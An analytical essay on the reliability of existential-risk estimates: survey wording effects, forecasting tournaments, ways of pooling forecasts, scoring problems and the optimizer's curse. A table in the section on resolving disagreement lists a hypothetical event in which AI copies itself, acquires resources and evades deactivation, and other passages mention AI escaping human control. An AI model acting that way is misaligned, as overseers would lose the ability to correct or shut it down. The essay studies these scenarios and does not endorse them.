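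Either format could mislead people. In everyday life, percentages mostly describe events with a real chance of happening, such as a party winning an election, and hardly anyone writes 0.00001%. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may therefore answer 1% or 2% and feel that this is low. People mostly meet "1 in X" in connection with lotteries and freak accidents, and the lightning example would have reinforced that association. People answering in this format can also make the event as unlikely as they like by typing more zeros. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement remarked that a 0.1% chance of extinction sounds low and a 1 in 1,000 chance sounds high, though they are equal.

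The lower answer, 1 in 15 million, isn't obviously better. It covers every cause of extinction, but both groups in the tournament put the chance of extinction from non-human causes alone at 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000, which is 600 times as high.

The graduates also answered in a third format, predicting the year in which humans would die out. Bridget Williams reports that their median answer was 2500. If they meant the year by which extinction was as likely as not, a constant risk would imply about an 11% chance by 2100. But they can't have thought very hard about these questions, because their median for the number of people still to be born was 9 billion. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, humanity will pass that total in the 2090s, long before 2500.

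Changing the format had much less effect on how the risks compared with each other. AI accounted for two fifths of the total risk when people answered in percentages and half of it when they answered in odds. These shares are rough because they are ratios of medians, but they suggest that people had some idea of AI's share of the total risk and almost no idea how large that total was.

The organisers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell which of the two lowered the answers. Readers of the announcement disagreed about which it was, and one proposed a test. One group would answer in percentages after seeing examples of rare events, such as a newborn's 0.00001% chance of becoming US president, and another would answer in odds after seeing common ones, such as the 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. If the examples matter more than the format, the first group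 should give lower estimates.

It is also unclear how far the effect extends to specialists. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected it to be smaller in the tournament, because most of the experts already held considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that a smaller effect could still be very large. If asking for odds lowered the experts' estimates only a thousandfold, their 3% for extinction by AI would become about 1 in 33,000. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the organisers listed better ways to elicit low probabilities as one of five topics for future research.

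### Wording effects among AI researchers

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which they tried several wordings. They asked respondents to assume that AI will one day outperform people at every task and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also answered one of three versions of a question about extinction or disempowerment.

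| Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effects | 5% | 9% |
| AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 10% | 19.4% |

Between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance, depending on how the question was worded. The lowest share is for the wording about extremely bad effects. The highest must be for the wording about inability to control AI, because only that wording had a median answer of 10%.

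These answers are inconsistent, because extinction through loss of control of AI is one kind of extinction by AI and so can't be more likely than extinction by AI in general, but its mean was about three points higher. Since Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, the groups should have held similar views, and a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. Their 2022 survey produced the same pattern, with medians of 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI in general. Naming a cause probably makes the disaster easier to picture, and events that are easy to picture seem more likely.

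The extremely bad category should include almost everything that the other three questions cover, and respondents could assume that very capable AI would exist, which should raise their estimates. Yet its mean was the lowest of the four, perhaps because respondents had to divide the probability between this category and four other outcomes.

The researchers' dates for advanced AI also depended on the wording. Some of them estimated the chance that AI would outperform people at every task within a given number of years, and their answers implied an even chance within 34 years. Others estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach a given level, and their answers implied an even chance within 17 years. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the combined forecast moved from 2047 to 2116, although the two milestones are very similar.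 The date affects estimates of extinction by 2100, because someone who expects the technology in 2116 has little reason to fear it this century.

According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, newspapers ran headlines in January 2024 saying that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The headlines left out that the survey question also covered disempowerment, and AI Impacts concedes that respondents may have given only a small part of their probability to literal extinction.

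Every version of the question asked for a percentage, so the similar medians don't show what the researchers would have answered in odds. AI Impacts has other reasons for thinking that respondents who answered 5% did not mean something far smaller. Someone who really guessed 0.0001% and wanted to give a whole number would enter 0 or 1. Many researchers answered 10% or 50%, which are even harder to explain as attempts to express a tiny chance. People who have thought about the subject for longer have had more time to compare it with other rare events, but their estimates are similar or somewhat higher.

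The first two arguments deal with rounding, but not with people who consider any answer below 5% overconfident, like titotal's imaginary friend who was asked about Yellowstone. The third is more persuasive, though the people who keep thinking about the danger may be those who were worried from the start.

### Anchors, lists and borrowed figures

In the 2022 tournament, 29 AI specialists estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2030, about eight years ahead. Their estimates, which titotal shows in a graph, run from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. titotal attributes part of this range to the lack of a natural limit on how small a probability can be. Someone who doesn't know the population of Tanzania can still be sure it is between ten thousand and a few billion, but a small probability could have any number of zeros after the decimal point.

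When people have so little to go on, a number they have just seen can sway their estimates even if it is irrelevant, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In one experiment, people gave higher estimates of the number of African countries in the UN after watching a roulette wheel stop at a high number. The tournament's organisers gave participants earlier expert estimates as background where these existed. Those estimates may also have acted as anchors, although they contained some relevant information.

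Listing causes separately may also raise estimates, as Sandberg and Bostrom suspected of their 2008 survey. Researchers could test this by asking one group for the total risk and another for the risk from each cause. If lists inflate estimates, the second group's figures should combine to more than the first group's total. In both the 2008 survey and the tournament, the listed causes came to less than the total. We would expect the opposite if people had exaggerated only the listed dangers. But the same people estimated the total, and reading the list may have raised that estimate too.

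Some people also treat ignorance as a reason to avoid very low numbers. Somebody could misuse technology for deflecting asteroids to steer one towards the Earth, and one writer considered it overconfident to put the chance of such misuse this century below 1 in 10,000. titotal replies that hardly anyone wants to kill billions of people, that the mission would need dozens or hundreds of collaborators, and that hitting the Earth is much harder than missing it. These are positive reasons for a low estimate, and without any such reasons, ignorance doesn't justify one in a million any more than it justifies 5%.

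Estimates also spread from person to person. titotal imagines a prominent researcher who offers 5% as a rough guess about a new danger. A few colleagues read it and settle on similar numbers, and newcomers then defer to what looks like a consensus. If the first guess had been 0.1%, the consensus might have formed around that.

Language models are an extreme example of estimates that agree without being independent. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models Grace and colleagues' general question about AI. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. Of the models' explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have published. If so, their answers add almost nothing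 to the human estimates they came from. More expensive models gave higher figures, but Kauk could not establish whether they understood the danger better.

Beard and colleagues recommend wider use of the Delphi technique, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. This limits the influence of a prominent member of the group, but it can't remove the influence of a book the experts all read years earlier.

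### Who chooses to answer

Specialists in a danger may give high estimates only because worried people chose to specialise in it. Suppose one student in ten thinks AI is very dangerous, and these students are ten times as likely as the others to go into AI safety. They will make up 53% of the specialists, even if nobody learns anything that changes their mind. The opposite may happen among people who build AI, since anyone who thinks a technology could end the world has a reason not to work on it.

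Defenders of the specialists reply that knowledge may have caused the concern. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least worried. In Grace and colleagues' survey, researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of very capable AI gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. But as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, the same pattern would appear if worried people read and thought more about the subject.

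Their paper also contains a more striking comparison, which is probably a mistake. It reports that 71% of those who had thought a lot, and 34% of those who had thought little, gave extremely bad effects more than a 10% chance. But the same appendix gives both groups a median of 5% on that question, and if 71% of a group had answered above 10%, its median would have been above 10% too.

A better test is whether people who did not choose the subject out of worry become more concerned as they learn about it. The superforecasters in the tournament come close to being such a group, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI fell slightly during the months of discussion. That counts against the idea that hearing the arguments is enough to cause concern, although exchanging written comments for a few months is not the same as studying the subject for years.

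One reader of the tournament announcement suggested that joining a long forecasting contest was a stranger decision for an expert than for a superforecaster. The experts who joined may therefore, in this reader's view, have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, such as the idea that humanity might soon die out. The reader proposed giving participants personality tests and recruiting a third group of academics from unrelated fields. If those academics also gave high estimates, specialist knowledge could not fully explain the experts' high estimates.

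AI Impacts has good evidence that the 5% median among AI researchers is not due to worried people being more likely to respond. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little about the subject. Some known differences in response rates would have lowered the result. For example, people who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply, and their median was 10%.

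Still, only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part. The evidence shows that enthusiasts' answers don't account for the median, but we can't tell from it how the other 85% would have answered.

### Combining the answers

Suppose five people put the chance of extinction at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. Their mean is 12.2% and their median is 1%. A third method, the geometric mean of the odds, takes four steps:

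1. Convert each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). The five answers become about 0.0001, 0.001, 0.0101, 0.111 and 1.
2. Multiply the odds together, which gives about 1.12 × 10⁻¹⁰.
3. Take the fifth root, because there are five answers. This gives combined odds, *o*, of 0.0102.
4. Convert back to a probability, *o*/(1 + *o*), which is about 1.0%.

The calculation uses the geometric mean of odds because the resulting probabilities of extinction and survival always add up to 100%. Geometric means of the probabilities themselves may not. For these five people, they are 0.87% for extinction and 85% for survival, which leaves 14% unaccounted for.

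The median and the geometric mean of the odds are almost equal here only because the answers are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. They respond very differently to changes in the answers:

| Method | Original five answers | Lowest answer becomes 1 in 100 billion | Highest answer becomes 99% | Two more people answer 10% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.2% | 12.2% | 22.0% | 17.3% |
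| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.0% | 0.04% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The mean is the right choice for someone who believes that one of the five has the correct probability but has no idea which. Each then has a one in five chance of being right, so the total probability of extinction is the average of their answers. But one person can dominate the mean, which would still be 10% if the other four had all answered zero.

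The geometric mean suits cases where everyone is estimating the same odds and their errors are independent. An estimate that is ten times too high then cancels out one that is ten times too low. The geometric mean also handles new evidence consistently. If a discovery doubles each person's odds, the combined odds double too, whereas the odds implied by the mean would rise by only about 51%. But one absurdly low answer can make the result 25 times lower, as the table shows.

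The median is easy to understand, and no single person can shift it much by exaggerating. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, on questions that have already resolved, the median of the tournament's forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasters by roughly one standard deviation. But the median ignores how worried the most worried people are. It also gives little protection against a biased choice of respondents. In the example, adding two worried people raises the median tenfold, a much larger increase than in either of the other two results.

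Grilo applied these methods to the tournament's forecasts of extinction, after converting them to annual risks. For extinction from any cause, the mean was 0.165% a year, the median 0.029% and the geometric mean of the odds 0.014%. Over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100, these rates give risks of about 12%, 2.2% and 1.1%. The method with the highest result gave a risk about 12 times that of the method with the lowest for extinction from any cause, 22 times for AI and 179 times for natural causes other than disease. The choice of forecaster mattered much more than the choice of method. For extinction from any cause, a forecaster near the top of the range gave an annual risk more than 60,000 times as high as one near the bottom.

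A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other answers are. Grilo reasonably left out the five forecasts of zero extinction risk, but this also removed the five most optimistic forecasters. If each of them had meant a risk of one in a trillion a year, including them would lower the geometric mean from about 0.014% to 0.0075% but hardly change the median.

The mean seems easier to defend for extinction than for most forecasts, because people disagree less through random error than through rival views of how fragile the world is, and one of those views may be right. But the mean gives every answer equal weight, so this defence works only if the people giving high answers deserve as much weight as everyone else, which taking the mean can't test. None of the methods corrects an error that all respondents share. If answering in percentages made everyone's odds ten times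 too high, the median and the geometric mean would both give odds ten times too high, and the mean would be too high as well.

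## Checking forecasters against what has happened so far

No way of combining forecasts will reveal a mistake that all the forecasters share, but comparing the forecasts with events might. More than a quarter of the century has passed, and some of the short-run questions in the 2022 tournament now have answers.

### Survival since 2003

Writers still repeat Rees's odds. Yetman (2026), in *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving*, wrote in November 2026 that Rees had given even odds "that we'd survive the century", although Rees was writing about present civilisation. By then, civilisation had survived for 23 years after his book came out, which might seem to count against his estimate.

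The absence of a catastrophe since 2003 is only weak evidence against Rees's estimate of a 50% risk by 2100. If that risk is spread evenly over the 97 years, the chance of reaching 2026 without a catastrophe was 0.5^(23/97), or about 85%. If the risk is only 1% per century, the chance was 0.99^0.23, or 99.8%. The outcome so far was therefore about 1.18 times as likely under the lower estimate. Someone who thought the two estimates equally plausible in 2003 should now give the lower one a probability of 54%.

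Waiting longer doesn't help much. Survival to 2100 would favour the lower figure by a factor of just under two, and at these rates civilisation would have to last until about 2330 for the factor to reach ten. Survival so far is even weaker evidence if most of the danger comes from technologies that arrive late in the century. If only five of Rees's 50 percentage points of risk fell before 2026, it would favour the lower figure by a factor of 1.05.

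Survival is better evidence against very high annual risks. If the risk were 10% a year, civilisation would have had only a 9% chance of lasting from 2003 to 2026, so anyone who believed in that risk in 2003 should have largely abandoned the belief by now. None of the estimates discussed earlier puts the annual risk nearly that high. Even Hubinger's estimate, a chance of more than 10% that AI kills everyone within a decade, will be hard to check this way. If he meant 10%, human survival until 2036 would be only 1.1 times as likely under a risk of 1% per century as under his estimate.

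### The bet between Rees and Pinker

A forecast of a smaller disaster with an earlier deadline is easier to test. On the website Long Bets, Rees predicted that one case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting before the end of 2020. Steven Pinker, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, accepted the bet in 2017. The stake was $400, with the winnings going to charity. Rees and Pinker describe the bet in their joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021).

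Ostertag quotes Rees's definitions in *All We Have Is Each Other*. Rees defined a "bioerror" as an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack. The count of casualties would ideally include people who needed hospital treatment, but not indirect deaths.

Rees argued that years of gradual progress can make people overconfident, because a single extreme event can undo that progress. A nuclear weapon requires large, conspicuous equipment, but hundreds of laboratories already study and modify dangerous pathogens. Pinker accepted that pandemics and wars are sometimes far worse than usual, but replied that any extreme and specific kind of event that has never happened before is unlikely. Few people want senseless destruction, and fewer still have the knowledge and discipline to engineer a pathogen. He also cited the year 2000 computer problem as a false prediction of disaster, though it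 is a doubtful example because repairs may have prevented the failures.

COVID-19 then caused far more than a million casualties. But Rees had excluded natural pandemics, so the result depends on where the virus came from. In January 2021 most experts thought it had passed to people from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner. Pinker and Rees still agreed at once to postpone the decision, because they could not rule out that an altered virus had escaped from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. That June they wrote that the bet might never be settled, and they do not appear to have settled it since.

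Writers still disagree about the evidence on the pandemic's origin. Science-Based Medicine reported in March 2026 that a natural origin remained much more likely. In August, Weissman (2026) argued that the first human infections almost certainly did not happen at the Wuhan market where many scientists think the pandemic began. He considers a laboratory origin much more probable, partly because of other evidence.

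A clear result of the bet would have been more informative than 23 years of survival. Suppose, for illustration, that Rees's view implied a 50% chance of such a disaster and Pinker's a 5% chance, since the bet didn't require either man to state a probability. A win for Rees would then have favoured his view by a factor of ten, and a win for Pinker would have favoured Pinker's by a factor of 1.9. Even so, the result would have been evidence about how often biological disasters happen, not about whether one could end civilisation.

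The bet also shows that a forecast can be impossible to score even when it names a date, a threshold and a cause. The tournament's long-run questions could have the same problem, since the answers to several of them depend on whether AI or an engineered pathogen caused a catastrophe.

### The tournament's first results

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the answers to 38 of the 172 questions from its 2022 tournament. They included four benchmarks of AI progress. Three were scores on standard tests: MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages. The fourth was the date when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems did so in July 2025. The two groups had given these probabilities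 to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Their median date for the olympiad result was 2035, compared with 2030 for the experts. Each of the four outcomes favours the experts' forecasts by a factor of two to four. Multiplying these factors gives about 65, but this greatly overstates the evidence because all four outcomes depended on how quickly language models improved.

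By contrast, both groups overestimated progress on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much, and the experts 60 times as much.

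The experts were therefore closer on AI and further off on both climate technologies. A general tendency to expect rapid progress would explain both results, since it makes forecasts more accurate in fast-moving fields and less accurate in slower ones. If so, their better AI forecasts are weaker evidence of special insight than they seem.

Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

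But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. The median of their forecasts did slightly better than the first rule, but not the second. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. This limits what such a test can show about extinction, because a rule that always predicts no change would be right about human extinction until it happened.

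The institute also checked whether forecasters' accuracy correlated with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the best forecasters had consistently given lower estimates of extinction risk, that would have been some reason to trust the lower figures.

### From short-run skill to the year 2100

Even a strong correlation would have been hard to interpret, because most evidence about forecasting skill covers periods of less than two years. In one large comparison of superforecasters with other people, the average question stayed open for 214 days. The tournament's questions about 2100 run for 78 years, about 130 times as long.

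Research on longer forecasts is scarce and mixed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, cites a long-term study in which experts were less accurate than crude statistical extrapolation at predicting political outcomes. It adds that progress in some technologies, such as computer hardware and solar energy, has been regular enough to forecast. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues studied forecasts of slow-moving changes in world politics. On at least some kinds of question, experts looking 25 years ahead were more accurate than simple extrapolation, but much less accurate than when they looked two years ahead or less. Both comparisons of experts with extrapolation are about politics, and the 2023 study covers only about a third of the time left until 2100.

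It is also hard to tell from results which forecaster is better when they disagree about small probabilities. Suppose that one forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 38 unlikely and unrelated events, and another gives each a 0.1% chance. If none of them happens, the result favours the second forecaster by a factor of only 1.4 (0.999^38 ÷ 0.99^38). It would take about 250 such questions, with no events, to favour the second forecaster by a factor of ten. The tournament's estimates of the chance of extinction by AI, 0.38% and 3%, differ by roughly the same ratio as these two forecasts, but human extinction is a single question rather than 250.

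More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by a factor of nine, while a no would favour the superforecasters by a factor of less than 1.1. Either answer would mainly test the two groups' views about the speed of AI progress, and a group could be right about that but wrong about whether AI will kill anyone.

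### What would change the two sides' minds

In the institute's smaller project, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics looked for events before 2030 that would bear on the risk itself. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. After discussions through April and May 2023, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

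Six of the worried participants had lowered their estimates and none had raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take the danger seriously after GPT-4 was released. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. Much of the change in this group therefore came from new opinions about how people would respond, rather than new discoveries about the technology.

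The participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible questions. Participants then made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four. For each question they estimated how likely a yes was, and how likely AI catastrophe would be if the answer were yes. The organisers worked out the estimate that followed from a no. These are some of the results:

| Event by 2030 | Chance of a yes: worried, sceptics | Worried group's risk estimate: if yes, if no | Sceptics' risk estimate: if yes, if no |
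|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25%, 1% | 25%, 22.8% | 1%, 0.1% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 11.5%, 2% | 40%, 18.9% | 0.2%, 0.12% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32.4% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 30%, 5% | 28%, 16.7% | 1%, 0.02% |
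| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10%, 20% | 20%, 23.8% | 0.12%, 0.1% |
| AI reaches a set level of forecasting skill | 33%, 19% | 26%, 21% | 0.2%, 0.1% |

Each number is a separate median, so the numbers in a row do not always fit together.

Whether evaluators would report these abilities by the end of 2030 was the best question for narrowing the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a sceptic they call Blake, who put the risk at 0.2%, and a worried participant they call Yael, who put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators reported the abilities, Blake would move to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, widening the gap to 30.3 points. If evaluators reported none, Blake would move to 0.196% and Yael to 19.4%, narrowing it to 19.2 points.

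Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two people's forecasts that the answer would be yes into a single probability of 22.2%. Weighting the two gaps by that probability gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, a reduction of one point. They report 21.48, a reduction of 5.35%. They seem to have taken that percentage from a separate calculation on a logarithmic scale and applied it to the gap. With either figure, Blake and Yael would move closer together only if nothing alarming happened.

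A sceptic's low estimate also limits how much they can expect to change their mind. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to news that would raise their estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the full 0.1%. So the sceptics aren't necessarily being stubborn when they expect the next few years to hardly change their estimates. The two groups also disagreed about when AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future, with a median forecast of 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics.

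Most of the questions remain open until 2030, but the one about mathematics has very probably resolved early, because AI has since solved problems that mathematicians had left unsolved. Both groups had thought this unlikely, and by their own medians it should lower the worried group's estimate by about four percentage points and raise the sceptics' by 0.02. So AI progress can surprise both groups without bringing their estimates much closer together.

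The question about forecasting skill is harder to judge. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared the latest models with forecasts people had made in a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but it is right that a fixed set of old human forecasts is a poor substitute for a live contest.

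Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about what the failure to converge meant. One thought it a bad sign for a long argument if careful people spent many hours on it and remained unconvinced. Another pointed out that the organisers had picked these people because they were sceptical, so their remaining unconvinced was weaker evidence than if they had been randomly chosen superforecasters. The second reader is right about the selection, but the organisers also picked the worried group for its views.

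### Scoring forecasts when nobody can collect

The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year for at least a million years. Confirming such a collapse would take too long to be useful, and no one would be left to confirm extinction.

This ruins the usual methods of rewarding accuracy. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of extinction is 10% and reports *r*. Under the squared penalty described earlier, the penalty is *r*² if people survive and (1 − *r*)² if they don't. The expected penalty is:

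0.9*r*² + 0.1(1 − *r*)²

If a forecaster believes the risk of extinction is 10% and reports it as *r*, their expected penalty under a squared-error scoring rule is 0.9*r*² + 0.1(1 − *r*)². This is lowest when *r* is 10%, so the forecaster does best by reporting their true belief. But nobody can impose a penalty after an extinction, so only the first term matters to the forecaster, and it is lowest when *r* is zero. Reporting zero also minimizes the penalty for a forecaster who believes the risk is 1% or 90%.

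Betting has the same problem. A ticket that pays £1 if humanity dies out is worthless however likely extinction is, because nobody would be left to collect. A ticket that pays £1 if humanity survives pays in every future where its owner could spend the money. We could therefore learn almost nothing about the risk from the prices of such tickets. Rees and Pinker's bet avoided this problem because it concerned a disaster with a million casualties, which would leave nearly everyone alive.

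A sceptic and a pessimist can bet on extinction if the pessimist is paid first. Suppose the sceptic hands over £100 at the end of 2026, and the pessimist promises to repay a larger sum at the end of 2050 if anyone is alive. At 3% interest, an ordinary £100 loan would grow to £203. A pessimist who puts the risk of extinction by then at 50% should be willing to promise up to £406, so both would be happy with, say, £300. But someone who puts the risk at 1% should promise no more than £205, and the £2 difference is much smaller than the uncertainty about interest rates or about whether the borrower will still have the money. Bets like this can therefore identify extreme pessimists, but they can't distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

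Reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used for its distant questions, pays people to predict what another group will answer, so nobody has to wait for the outcome. Its weakness is that it rewards agreement. If everyone expects the other group's median to be 1% and one forecaster finds good evidence that the risk is 5%, that forecaster still earns most by answering 1%, unless the other group is likely to find the same evidence. The best answer would have been 20% if everyone had expected 20%, and no result will ever correct a shared mistake about extinction.

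The organisers can reduce this problem by asking people to predict the answers of a group that has no reason to misstate its beliefs. The payments then encourage people to work out what that group believes, but they can't make the group more accurate.

People already rely heavily on the opinions of those who think like them. In the smaller project, the most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and for the worried group, whether alignment researchers would become less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants would take it as a sign of surprising new evidence if people they trust changed their minds. That is reasonable if those people have found evidence of their own, but if they are relying on one another in the same way, a whole group can keep an estimate that none of them has checked.

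## Using or setting aside the numbers in decisions

A government must decide how much to spend this year on preventing catastrophe before anyone knows which forecasters were right. Some writers think it should use rough estimates because the alternatives are worse. Others think estimates this weakly supported shouldn't be used in public policy.

### The case for using rough numbers

Ord argues that we can't set priorities among the dangers without some idea of their relative size. His estimates for them differ by factors of many thousands, so money spent on the wrong dangers would achieve very little.

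In *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics*, Alexander (2013) describes a student who refused to estimate the chance that a computer would break down in the next month, because any number would be made up. Alexander replies that even an invented 5% reflects the knowledge that computers seldom break. Even if the true figure were 20%, the guess would be better than a random number between 0 and 100.

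Alexander points out that even informed intuition, the more serious alternative to calculation, can be further off than a guess. In a well-known exercise, most doctors put the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer at about 80%, when the answer is 7.8%. In another experiment, people would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. Alexander admits that arithmetic can also mislead, since a tiny chance of an enormous reward can seem to justify giving everything to a cult. He therefore wants people to consult both the calculation and their intuition.

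In a later essay, *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, he argues that words like "unlikely" hide differences that matter. "Unlikely" could mean a 5% or a 25% chance of people landing on Mars by 2050, and a space agency might plan differently for each. He also argues that giving a probability doesn't imply knowing much. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and 50% is also the right answer for a process someone knows nothing about. People can ask separately how much evidence supports a number. His own estimate of the chance that AI destroys all humans before 2100 is 20%.

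Alexander is right that numbers make communication clearer. Without them, Ord and MacAskill could both have called existential risk "serious", and nobody would have noticed that Ord's estimate was about 17 times MacAskill's. But a clearly stated belief can still be wrong, and Alexander's evidence that such numbers are accurate comes from forecasters answering questions that are settled soon. Ord's argument about priorities may work with less accurate numbers, because it depends mainly on the relative sizes of the risks. In the surveys of college graduates, changing the wording of the questions hardly affected AI's share of the total estimated risk.

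### The case against using them in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to governments relying on extinction forecasts, though they don't object to such forecasting as an academic activity and think it may help companies. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy must justify restricting people's freedom, and that a forecaster's hunch is not a justification. Their main example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would definitely burden the people and companies that use those models.

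They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: similar past cases, a reliable theory, or the forecaster's record. They find no similar cases for extinction by AI, and no theory comparable to the physics of asteroid impacts. To show that a record can't help either, they imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, being 95% sure that the first would outscore the second would take about a hundred million forecasts under a logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the squared penalty described earlier. A forecaster who gives one-in-a-million risks a probability of 1% could therefore still have an excellent record.

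Those totals are large partly because only one question in a hundred in the example has a true probability below 1%. A test of only unlikely events would need a few hundred questions, as in the earlier comparison of forecasts of 1% and 0.1%. It would be harder to find that many questions that test the same judgement as forecasting extinction by AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about false authority, because experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes an investment strategist who told CNBC that it was 50/50 whether AI would destroy humanity by mid-century.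 The average viewer would understandably take this as an estimate of how likely the event is, without knowing how little it was based on.

Hickman (2024), who works at Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for such events are useful in general and can be useful for policy. A reader of the original essay objected that if nobody can estimate existential risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase it. They had argued in a note that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That rule is reasonable for ordinary legislation, but less convincing when inaction may also expose people to a danger they never agreed to.

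### The optimizer's curse

titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, argues that the act of ranking dangers inflates the estimate at the top. Suppose one danger has a true risk of 0.25% and another 1%, and a researcher estimates them at 2% and 1.1%. The first now looks like the greater danger, and its estimate is eight times too high. When someone ranks many uncertain estimates, the one in first place has probably got there with the help of an error in its favour. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse.

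To find out how large the effect might be, titotal simulated a researcher who ranks 100 dangers:

1. The true risks follow a power law, in which dangers at least ten times as large are ten times as rare. The smallest is one in ten million.
2. The researcher's estimate of each risk is within a factor of 100 of the truth about 68% of the time.
3. The researcher picks the danger with the highest estimate.

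In one run, the top danger had an estimated risk of 6.64% and a true risk of 0.00002%. Over several thousand runs, the median overestimate was about 60,000-fold. With only ten dangers, the median was about 1,000-fold.

The curse also inflates estimates most for the dangers people know least about. titotal ran a version with 50 well-studied dangers and 50 speculative ones, differing only in the size of their errors. The top speculative danger typically looked 175 times as great as the top well-studied one, but was really about a quarter as great. Ord put the risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war. titotal argues that someone with Ord's estimates could reasonably conclude that nuclear war was the greater danger if they thought the AI estimate was much less certain.

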